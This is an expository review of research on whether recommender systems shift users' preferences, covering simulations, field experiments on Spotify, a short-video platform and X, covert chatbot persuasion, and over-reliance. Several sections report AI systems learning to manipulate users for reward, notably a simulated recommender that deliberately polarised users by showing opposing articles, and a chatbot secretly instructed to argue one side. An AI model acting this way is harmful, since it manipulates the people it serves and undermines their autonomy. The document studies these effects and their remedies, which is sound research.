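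Facebook has used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications to people's phones. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, explain that the company's earlier models predicted whether a person would click on a notification and whether it would lead to a meaningful interaction, but missed effects that appeared long after the decision. The new system estimates the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sends it only if sending is better by a large enough margin. It is rewarded for activity on Facebook and penalized slightly for each notification. Facebook retrained it every day on batches of tens of millions of records, and reported a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions.

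A second system handled notifications to people who manage Facebook pages. Its training data covered several weeks so the model could learn how these people responded over a longer period. Gauci and colleagues report that it improved daily, weekly and monthly measures without lowering the quality of notifications, whereas earlier models had increased activity but somewhat reduced quality.

At least one large company has therefore deployed systems that aim at long-term engagement. But these systems only choose whether to send a message, and a reminder may bring a user back more often without changing what they want. Flodorner, another commenter in the forum discussion, pointed out that the paper doesn't make clear whether a system without planning would have done as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans (whose simulation appears below) and Carroll and colleagues both describe growing use of reinforcement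 learning in recommendation, including for choosing content.

The way a company selects its models can also introduce planning. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's results, revealed if the training method would lead the system to learn that behaviour given enough data and capacity, and pursued if the system behaves that way. In the two-item example, the incentive to show Y is present for every system, but training that rewards only the next click does not reveal it.

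Krueger and colleagues tested whether population-based training might reveal such an incentive. This method trains several models side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A model that happens to shift its users towards easily predicted interests may score better at the next comparison and be copied, even if its own training rewards only immediate results. In a simulated news service, this selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers also tried moving models between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This removed the effect in simpler tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

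Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a recommender for a few weeks and keep the one with the highest engagement. If one version builds habits or tastes that raise engagement within those weeks, the company will tend to keep it, even though neither the engineers nor the algorithm planned the effect.

### User tampering in a simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation to test whether a planner would learn to change its users, which they call user tampering. They define tampering as learnable if the system could get more reward by influencing users' interests. A system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. This second definition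 makes the question raised in the forum precise.

The simulated service made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on articles from the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the other two. Whenever the service showed users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

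The trained system treated left-wing users in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed them left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which strengthened their preference for the left. It then showed them mostly left-wing articles until the end. Right-wing users got the reverse treatment. The system followed the initial preferences of the centrist user, whom the simulated rule did not polarise.

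The second phase is good evidence of tampering within the simulation, because showing people articles they seldom click on would make little sense if it had no effect on them. The gain was small, however, since a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the training repeatedly arrived at the polarising strategy when a less manipulative one was available. The similar rewards also suggest that a company might lose little by ruling out the polarising strategy. The comparison is imperfect, since the random phase also showed users some opposing articles and so polarised them by accident.

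The experiment shows that a standard learning method can discover and use an effect of this kind. It doesn't show that real users respond this way, because the researchers wrote the response into the simulation. They also used a simple learning method that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, unlike the methods large services use.

### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022), a team that includes Russell, propose that companies estimate the effect of a new recommender on preferences before deploying it. They start with ordinary logs, which record the lists that a service showed each user and the item the user chose from each list. Since the logs contain no direct record of preferences, the method assumes a rule that connects preferences to choices:

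probability of choosing an item ∝ (item's share of the list) × e^(β × item's current value to the user)

The number β controls how consistently the user picks items they value more. If β is 1 and two items are equally common in the list, the user is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an item worth 2 to them as an item worth 1.

The researchers then train a neural network on the logs to estimate a user's preferences at the next visit from everything the user has seen and chosen so far. Nobody can check that estimate directly, so the training procedure uses the rule to predict the user's next choice from it and compares the prediction with the actual choice. To predict well, the network has to learn how choices tend to change after people see particular lists.

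The trained network can stand in for users when the researchers test a new policy, or way of selecting items. Suppose Nora's log covers ten visits to her music service. The network estimates her preferences at the eleventh visit, the new policy selects a list, and the computer draws her choice at random using the probabilities from the choice rule. It adds the list and the choice to her log, then does the same for the twelfth visit. Many runs give a range of tastes Nora might develop under the new policy.

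To decide which changes are unwanted, Carroll and colleagues choose reference preferences that they regard as fairly safe and measure how far the policy moves users away from them. One reference is the user's initial preferences. Another is the preferences the user would develop if the service recommended items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. The distance is the value of the chosen items according to the user's new preferences, minus their value according to the reference preferences. The choice of reference raises ethical questions that belong with the discussion of autonomy.

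Finally, they train a policy to choose items that score highest when the user's current, initial and natural preferences are added together. Suppose track A scores 9, 2 and 3 on these, and track B scores 7, 6 and 6. A system trained only on current preferences would favour A, while the penalised system would favour B, by 19 to 14.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users who all started with similar preferences. They made these users choose more consistently when their preferences lay in certain other regions, which gave a planner an incentive to shift their preferences there. The table shows the average total value of the items users chose, according to each set of preferences.

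| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised planner produced the highest engagement and drove users' preferences towards a single region. Judged by users' original preferences, the items they eventually chose had slightly negative value. The penalty kept users much closer to both references but reduced the planner's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company might well disagree.

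The team trained these policies on the simulated users themselves. A company would want to avoid testing a policy that might manipulate people on real users, so the team also trained planners using only the network's imitation of users. On the sum of the three values, the penalised planner then scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network's estimates gave a useful warning because they ranked the two correctly, but they understated the danger by putting the unpenalised planner's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

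These results all come from simulation, and the team deliberately chose a setting in which a planner would manipulate users. With real users, the network would need logs from varied recommendation policies, because it could hardly predict the effect of recommendations unlike any in its data. It could also misclassify boredom or new information as a change in preference. The method is better described as a warning system for changes in behaviour, some of which will be preference shifts.

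### When the standard of success can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) examines why the problem is so hard to remove. Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a score to each outcome. If the score comes from a user's reactions, and the system can change how the user reacts, then it can change the standard by which it is judged.

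In the paper's main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw them. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, because he judges it by his original preferences, and gains 100 for each later one, because by then he judges it as a believer. The total is 0 after two steps and positive after that, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur does best over any longer period by always showing him conspiracy theories. As with item Y, later gains outweigh an early loss, but here the result clearly goes against the user's original preferences.

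One response is to judge every outcome by the user's initial preferences, but this protects Bob only if he starts out sceptical. If he starts out as a believer, the system does best by showing him conspiracy theories for ever, and it is not rewarded for helping him change his mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a milder version of this problem. If someone becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the service, a system tied to their old preferences would go on showing them little political content.

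Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that it would require the system to do nothing in many settings. They also found that people's judgement of an example could change with the story attached to it, even when the mathematics stayed the same. For example, a version of Bob's case in which the influence helped him would give the system the same incentives. This result is theoretical and does not measure how often real systems influence people, but it implies that no formula based only on rewards and preferences can reliably separate education from manipulation.

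### Narrowing without planning

A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to change its users, but it may still change them. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the unpenalised one-step policy also pushed preferences towards one region, though less strongly than the planner. Similarly, in the two-item example, if a one-step system shows Y once by chance and detects that the user's probability of clicking on it has risen to 0.8, it will show Y instead of X from then on.

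Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modeled this process mathematically in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. In their simulation, each user has an interest score for every item, and a score of m gives a click probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The score changes by a small amount d after a click and by −d after a showing without a click. Suppose d is 0.01 for some item. With a score of 0, the user clicks half the time, so the expected change is zero. With a score of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, and the score rises by about 0.0046 per showing on average. With a score of −1, it falls by the same amount. Mild likes and dislikes therefore both tend to grow stronger as long as the service keeps showing the item.

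Jiang and colleagues call the process degenerate if a user's interest in an item moves arbitrarily far from where it started. They proved that this happens under fairly weak conditions if the service shows the item infinitely often. Above some level, interest must always have a chance of rising further, and below that level it must always have a chance of falling further. If each change is also limited in size, and the average drift away from the middle stays above some minimum at high and low levels, interest eventually moves off in one direction and does not return.

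Even if the score moves arbitrarily far, behaviour changes little once the score is high. A rise from 5 to 10 increases the probability of a click only from 99.3% to 99.995%. The practical effect comes earlier, when a few items push everything else off the list.

Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders, each showing five items from a catalogue of 100 at every one of 5,000 steps. The user's interests drifted fastest under a recommender that knew which items' scores would rise most with repeated clicks and showed those. This also maximised long-run engagement, as an ideal planner would. Drift was next fastest under a recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly and showed the five highest-scoring items. It was slower under two methods that learned from clicks while exploring less familiar items, and slowest under random recommendation. Under every recommender except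 the random one, the user's strongest interests and the items on display soon narrowed to the same five.

Planning therefore sped up the drift but was not needed to start it. A recommender with perfect information about the user's current interests caused faster drift than one that learned from clicks. Jiang and colleagues also found that adding a little randomness to the perfectly informed recommender sped up the drift further, because it came across items by chance in which the user's interest could grow more than in their initial favourites. More randomness slowed the drift again.

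Their most effective remedy was to combine continuous exploration with a growing catalogue, so that no item has to appear indefinitely. Even this failed for the two perfectly informed recommenders, which kept showing the items they ranked highest. In a different model, Lankireddy and colleagues examined an algorithm that assumes users' tastes are fixed, even though its recommendations pull those tastes towards the recommended items. The algorithm could still learn what users liked under some conditions, but versions that explored less could polarise preferences.

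These results rest on assumptions about how people respond. Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent and consider one user at a time. They acknowledge that studying the process in practice would require a good measure of users' hidden interests. The simulation shows what would happen if clicking on something made people like it more, but field studies are needed to find out how often it does.

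### Familiarity, boredom and short trials

People also tire of things, which can make a narrow feed unpleasant even for someone whose preferences haven't changed. Samsun Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, published a mathematical model of this in 2026. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight explains that listeners need some exposure to an unfamiliar style to appreciate it, but enjoy it less after too much.

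A service can misjudge such listeners if its trials are too short. Suppose Nora knows little flamenco and would get 3, 5 and 8 units of enjoyment from it over the next three months if the service kept playing it. She has heard a lot of pop, and her enjoyment of it would fall from 6 to 5 to 4. Pop would give her more enjoyment in a one-month trial (6 units to 3) and a two-month trial (11 to 8), but flamenco would give her more over three months (16 to 15). Knight argues that companies typically test changes for weeks or months, while appreciation of a genre can take years to develop. He suggests that a modern recommender would have dropped early hip-hop because listeners accustomed to disco and funk would not have engaged with it at first.

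This mistake can occur even if the service correctly models how familiarity works. A second mistake occurs when the service treats engagement as a fixed measure of quality. It then counts Nora's boredom with an overplayed song as evidence that the song is poor, and her initial indifference to flamenco as evidence that flamenco is poor. Its predictions can be very accurate as long as it keeps making the same recommendations, because those recommendations produce the responses it predicts. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium.

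*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports mathematical proofs that the mistaken system's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero. The system may alternate between a good item that it has overplayed and a worse one, without learning that a rest would restore enjoyment of the good item. The article also reports 1,000 simulated trials in which moderate prediction errors improved users' long-run satisfaction, because the errors gave users a break from their favourites and enough exposure to unfamiliar items to start enjoying them. Knight adds that too much randomness makes users worse off, since the service then wastes its information about them.

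Knight and Jiang and colleagues judge randomness by different standards. If a listener comes to love hip-hop through accidental exposure, the result is a gain in satisfaction under Knight's model but a move away from the listener's initial interests under Jiang and colleagues' measure. Jiang and colleagues' simulation also leaves out boredom in the usual sense, so a favourite item can hold its place indefinitely. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither establishes how much randomness a company should use. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines the useful limit as the point at which more exploration no longer improves users' experience and may reduce engagement or relevance.

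Russell worries about systems that give up clicks now to change users later, whereas Knight worries about systems that won't do so even when it would help users acquire a taste. Evaluating systems over a longer period could reduce the boredom in Knight's model but also strengthen the incentive in Russell's argument, because later engagement rises in both cases. A company would need evidence other than engagement to know which had happened.

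Knight's model, like the others, uses no data from real listeners. A direct test would have to follow people for years to see them develop an appreciation and then tire of it. Dolan suggests comparing listeners who get highly personalised recommendations with those who get more random or human-chosen ones, or comparing streaming records from before and after services introduced closely targeted algorithms.

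## What long-run evidence shows about tastes in music, film and shopping

Two large field experiments give better evidence than a simulation can of how recommendations affect people over time. One tested a shelf of podcasts for two weeks and the other a campaign of about a week, and researchers tracked users for roughly two months after each. They recorded what people played and for how long, so any conclusion about preferences is inferred from choices.

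### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. From 18 April to 2 May 2019, the app showed both groups in the experiment a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home page. For one group, a model picked the ten using each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of the same gender, age group and country. The experiment compares personalised recommendations with popular ones, so it doesn't show what people would have played without the shelf.

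Users with the personalised shelf streamed 28.9% more podcasts, although the averages were low, at about 0.10 per user against 0.08. The increase came from more people trying a podcast. Those who would have listened with either shelf streamed slightly fewer with the personalised one.

The researchers measured the variety in one person's listening by its Shannon entropy. If s is the share of the person's streams in a category, then:

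entropy = −(sum over all categories of s × ln s)

Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, someone who splits their streams equally between comedy and sport scores 0.69, and someone who splits them equally between three categories scores 1.10. A separate measure showed how far each listener's mix of categories was from the group's average mix. The table shows the effect of personalisation on each outcome, broken down by where in the app people started the podcast.

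| Where the stream began | Podcasts streamed | Variety within one person's listening | Differences between listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the app | +28.9% | −11.5% | +6.0% |
| Home page | +55.8% | −17.7% | +14.0% |
| Elsewhere, such as search or the user's library | +10.5% | −3.3% | No clear change |

Personalisation narrowed each person's listening and made listeners' choices less alike. The variety figures cover only people who streamed something, and the personalised shelf attracted extra listeners, so part of the difference in variety could come from who was listening. But Holtz and colleagues also estimated a fall in variety among people who would have listened whichever shelf they saw.

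The last row of the table is the most relevant to preferences, because the shelf appeared only on the home page. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalised recommendations may have changed what people looked for on their own. A simpler explanation is that the shelf disappeared once a user had played or followed a podcast, so someone who enjoyed the first episode often had to find the next one elsewhere in the app, even if their tastes had not changed.

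The follow-up is also evidence against a lasting change. The researchers tracked the same users until mid-July, and the effects shrank quickly and in some cases vanished. Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May, so from then on both groups got the same kind of recommendations, though their earlier ones had differed. Only the first few weeks of the follow-up are therefore a clean test of whether the effects lasted. Within those limits, the experiment shows that the recommendations had a sizeable effect on choices, and that this effect largely ended when the recommendations did. Two weeks of recommendations may also be too short for anyone to acquire a taste.

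### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

The company did not update the podcast recommendations during the experiment. Most services adjust their recommendations to what users do, so a brief intervention can have effects that last for weeks, whether or not anyone's taste has changed.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users, until one of the videos had appeared in each user's feed. The researchers analysed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 from the control group.

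About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. The table gives the increase in use across the whole treatment group, most of whom never received a reminder.

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +14.75% | +2.18% |
| Weeks 1 to 6 afterwards | +3.6% to +6.9% | +0.8% to +1.0% |
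| Weeks 7 and 8 afterwards | +3.6% to +6.9% | No clear change |

Late-night use rose by an estimated 93% among people who received a reminder only because of the campaign, which is a very large effect for one short video. The researchers calculated their standard errors as if each day of a user's activity were a separate observation, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The increases during the campaign are too large for this to matter, but smaller changes, such as those in the mix of videos, are less certain.

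Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them, much as Nora's music service had played her too little jazz. The reminders produced new data, and the system changed its recommendations accordingly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in users' feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group (about 4.07% of all videos, compared with 3.92%), while the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, did not change.

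This explanation is plausible but less certain than the increase in use. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than the share of gaming videos. People may also watch more gaming videos at night, so a group that stays up later could watch more of them for that reason alone. Luo and colleagues consider habit an unlikely cause because it would lead people to repeat their old viewing patterns, but a new habit of staying up later would fit much of the evidence.

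The experiment's effects on engagement outlasted the campaign, but the recommender kept running throughout the follow-up. If the system had learned to choose better videos, people would have kept watching more even if their preferences had not changed. To distinguish better recommendations from changed preferences, the researchers would have needed to give both groups an identical feed after the campaign.

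### Longer records without a control group

Records of ordinary use cover much longer periods, but they make it harder to tell what caused a change. Holtz and colleagues describe an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and others, who found that people's listening was more diverse when they chose the music than when an algorithm did. Users who came to listen more diversely did so by moving away from algorithmic recommendations. The recommendations may have been limiting the variety of their listening, or the users may have become curious about other music for some unrelated reason and started searching for it.

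*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) summarises a study of the film site MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that the films users came across became slightly less diverse over time. The decline was smaller among users who followed the site's recommendations than among those who did not. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so this does not prove that the recommendations slowed the decline, but it makes them a less likely cause of it.

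Both studies measured how varied people's consumption was, and neither tested what happened after recommendations stopped. Variety is also an incomplete measure of influence, because recommendations could change what someone consumes without changing how varied it is.

Rystrøm tried to measure influence more directly, using Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The analysis uses a quantity called the barrier to exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, proposed as a measure of the effort a user must make before a system recognises that their preference has changed. It starts with a score for each category of book in each period:

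category score = sum over the books rated of (stars given × relevance of the book to the category)

A user's normal range for a category is anything within two standard deviations of their recent average score. In Rystrøm's version, a user's preference counts as changed when their score goes from above this range to below it. The barrier to exit is the sum of the scores in between.

Suppose Nora's thriller score rises above her normal range, is 9, 7 and 4 in the next three periods, and then drops below the range. Her barrier to exit is the sum of those three scores, 20. If the scores in between had been 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, it would have been 34. The higher total is meant to reflect that she had to send more signals before the system detected that she had moved on from thrillers.

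From about 51 million ratings, Rystrøm found just over 50,000 users with a measurable barrier. After adjusting for how many ratings each person made during the period in question, the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years. This is the pattern that would appear if Amazon had made it steadily harder for readers to change their preferences, but there are several other ways to produce it:

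- The score adds up stars, so it rises if reviewers become more generous.
- It also rises if people rate books that fit their category more closely. The data had no ready-made relevance scores, so Rystrøm estimated them from how often category labels occurred together.
- A growing catalogue could keep readers in a category for longer. Someone who might have run out of good thrillers in 1999 would have had plenty in 2018, with or without recommendations.
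- Few of the observations come from the early years, so a small number of unusual readers could affect the trend.

Another problem is that the barrier-to-exit measure covers only people who rated more than 20 books and whose score crossed from one side of the range to the other. This excludes anyone so attached to thrillers that they never left, although they are just the sort of reader the theory is about. Ratings are also a poor record of what Amazon's system responds to, since it probably relies more on purchases and browsing. Rystrøm accepts that the analysis provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation. It uses public ratings, which partly reflect opinions but exist only for books that people chose to rate. It also can't show whether any effect would outlast the recommendations, because Amazon never turned them off.

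### More variety for each person, less for the group

On Spotify, personalisation narrowed each person's listening while making listeners less alike. A recommender can also do the reverse, broadening each person's listening while making listeners more alike. Suppose four people each play only their favourite artist, and each has a different favourite. If a recommender introduces them all to the same band and each gives it half their plays, each person now hears two artists instead of one, but they have half their listening in common.

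| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Artists each person plays | 1 | 2 |
| Artists the four play between them | 4 | 5 |
| Share of all plays going to the most popular artist | 25% | 50% |
| Overlap between any two people | 0 | 1/3 |

The overlap between two people is the number of artists they both play divided by the number that at least one of them plays. Each person now hears more artists, and the group hears one more in total, but their tastes look more alike and half of all plays go to one band.

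Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox. Holtz and colleagues cite an example from a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, where introducing a recommender left individual diversity the same or higher but reduced diversity across the whole group. The result on Spotify may have been the opposite partly because the control group there saw popular podcasts, which already pointed people towards the same shows. The two experiments also used different algorithms and measured diversity differently.

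Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, examined the paradox in simulations based on purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The researchers tested eight recommendation models and varied how often simulated users chose from a list of 20 recommendations, from never to always. Each simulation covered two years, with the model retrained every month.

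They measured concentration by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when nearly all of it goes to a few. At the end of the two years, simulated Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly. The effect on individual Amazon customers was weaker, and their purchases as a group became more concentrated. Under one model, the group's Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody used the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. On Last.fm, the same model mostly spread people's plays more evenly over artists they already knew, without leading them to new ones.

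Barlacchi and colleagues then followed each simulation over time and concluded that the apparent widening is an illusion, because individual variety fell over the two years however often users relied on recommendations. It fell even when users ignored the recommendations completely, so the recommendations can't be the whole cause. The rule for unaided choices probably contributed. It drew 40% of a user's options from the items they had already consumed most and another 40% from the most popular items overall, which would tend to narrow anyone's consumption.

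The comparison between users who relied on recommendations to different degrees is therefore more informative than the trend over time. But the comparison is based on simulated consumption, with no independent measure of taste, and the researchers did not test what would happen if the recommendations stopped.

### Political opinions on YouTube and X

Experiments on politics have an advantage over these studies because researchers usually ask people for their opinions instead of inferring them from what people watch. However, a changed opinion may only reflect new information.

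*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States. In three of them, participants used a copy of YouTube's interface to watch up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the others, two did.

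The slanted recommendations raised the proportion of liberal videos watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. If viewers had chosen at random, the shift would have been about 12 points, so liberals' own choices offset about half the slant.

Opinions hardly changed, and most of the differences were indistinguishable from zero on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In one experiment, slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, so the null results are informative. The first video, which the researchers assigned to moderates at random, did affect opinions. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed people sequences of increasingly extreme videos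 and again found little effect.

The viewing sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered the final survey right afterwards. The experiments therefore suggest that large immediate effects on these two issues are unlikely, but they can't show whether the small effects lasted or what months of slanted recommendations would do.

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues lasted much longer, about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 users completed it. Among people who had been reading posts in chronological order, switching to the algorithmic feed shifted opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party allegiance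 and their feelings towards the two parties did not change.

Switching off X's algorithm had no significant effect on any of these opinions. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, also found no effect on political attitudes from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that an algorithm can have a lasting influence despite such results, because X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

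That would explain the difference between the two directions, but the evidence for persistence is indirect. Nobody measured the long-term algorithm users' opinions before they first saw the algorithmic feed. These users may also differ from the 24% who had switched from the platform's default to the chronological feed. And if the explanation is right, the algorithm's influence continued after it was turned off partly because users still saw posts from accounts it had suggested. As on the Chinese video platform, what looks like a lasting change in users may depend on their continuing to see different content.

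Experiments on individual users can also miss effects that reach all users. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* gives the example of people who change what they post because they know what the algorithm rewards. Their posts reach users in the control group too, so comparing the groups would not reveal the change.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

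Researchers can also test gradual influence by instructing a chatbot to favour one side whenever a subject comes up. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After a month of normal use, they instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, but only when the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. Universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone. For the other participants, the chatbot had no such instruction.

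After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The researchers also gave some participants who had used the ordinary chatbot a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

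Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the site. But rarity doesn't explain everything, and a passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Among people who encountered the arguments because of the instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people with few openings, but their opinions moved no further.

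Velez and colleagues measured these opinions at the end of the eight weeks, so they don't know whether the small shift lasted. In a separate test on the same site, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

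### From political opinions to consumer tastes

Evidence about political opinions is an imperfect guide to tastes in music, films or products. People often hold political opinions as members of a group and hear about the issues from many sources, so a feed is only one of many influences. In its account of the X experiment, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than deeper political identities. A preference for one kind of podcast over another has less to hold it in place and might change more easily than either.

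On the other hand, people often create political content to change others' minds. It contains arguments and factual claims, and someone who thinks worse of a politician after reading them may have the same values as before. A song contains no arguments for liking it, so if it changes a listener's taste, it probably does so through repeated listening, as in Knight's model of how people learn to enjoy an unfamiliar style.

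The amount of exposure also differs, since the chatbot brought up basic income in a small fraction of conversations, while a music service that favours a genre can play it for hours every day. The 1-point shift therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what a music service could do in eight weeks. The larger shift on X also doesn't show that a recommender can change which songs people enjoy.

In the YouTube experiments, slanted recommendations readily changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. That difference is more likely to carry over to music and shopping than the size of any effect. If it does, records of plays and purchases will tend to exaggerate how much people's preferences have changed.

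## When people follow recommendations that are worse than their own choice

A recommendation can lead someone to a worse choice without changing what they want. Suppose Nora needs a phone charger and would have picked a good one for $25, but the shop recommends an identical one for $31 and she buys that. She would still rather pay less, but she relied on the shop's judgement instead of her own.

Reliance means acting on a recommendation instead of one's own judgement. It is justified if the recommendation is better than what the person would have chosen alone, and over-reliance if it is worse. Rejecting a better recommendation is under-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is an action, whereas trust is a state of mind. For example, someone in a hurry might take a shop's first suggestion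 even though they distrust the shop.

How often people follow recommendations proves little by itself. Suppose Nora and another customer, Omar, each receive 100 recommendations, 80 better than what they would have chosen alone and 20 worse. Each follows 80 of the 100.

| | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation better than own choice | Justified reliance (Nora 76, Omar 60) | Under-reliance (Nora 4, Omar 20) |
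| Recommendation worse than own choice | Over-reliance (Nora 4, Omar 20) | Justified rejection (Nora 16, Omar 0) |

Nora follows a fifth of the bad recommendations, while Omar follows all of them and rejects a quarter of the good ones. A company that records only acceptances would see no difference between them. To detect the difference, a researcher has to find out what each would have chosen alone, either by asking for a choice before showing the recommendation or by comparing them with similar people who get no recommendations. The researcher also needs a standard of quality, which is easier to find for chargers than for songs.

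It can be rational to rely on a service that is usually right when checking its recommendations takes effort, even though doing so sometimes leads to a worse choice.

### Recommending products that are plainly worse

In *Algorithm Overdependence*, Banker and Khetani (2019) recommended products that were plainly worse than others on the same screen, which avoided most doubts about quality. In their first experiment, people answered questions about their phone use and travel, watched a waiting screen while software supposedly analysed the answers, and then chose one of six portable chargers. The software ignored the answers and randomly recommended either two good chargers or inferior versions of the same two. A control group saw no recommendations.

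In a later version of the experiment, the twins in one pair had the same features but cost $24.99 and $30.99. The twins in the other pair both cost $14.99, but one could charge a phone four times and the other only three and a half. The table gives the percentage of people who chose an inferior twin.

| Product | People | Inferior twin recommended | Better twin recommended | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
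| Chargers | 157 | 49% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Headphones | 143 | 32% | 2.9% | Not tested |
| Chargers, with two or nine features listed | 533 | 45% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

About 9% of the control group in the first experiment made the mistake without a recommendation, so the bad recommendations account for roughly 40 of the 49 percentage points.

The headphone experiment gives the most direct evidence of over-reliance, because some participants chose a pair before they saw any recommendation. Among those who then saw the inferior pair recommended, 77% had first chosen its better twin, but only 60% chose the better twin in the end. When the software recommended the better twin, the share choosing it rose from 83% to 88%. All the headphones cost the same, so people could not have taken a higher price as a sign of quality. Two randomly drawn participants received the headphones they had chosen.

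Banker and Khetani propose that people follow bad recommendations when they believe the algorithm knows more than they do. Limited effort does not explain the results well, because people in the larger charger experiment followed bad recommendations about as often when they had two features to compare as when they had nine.

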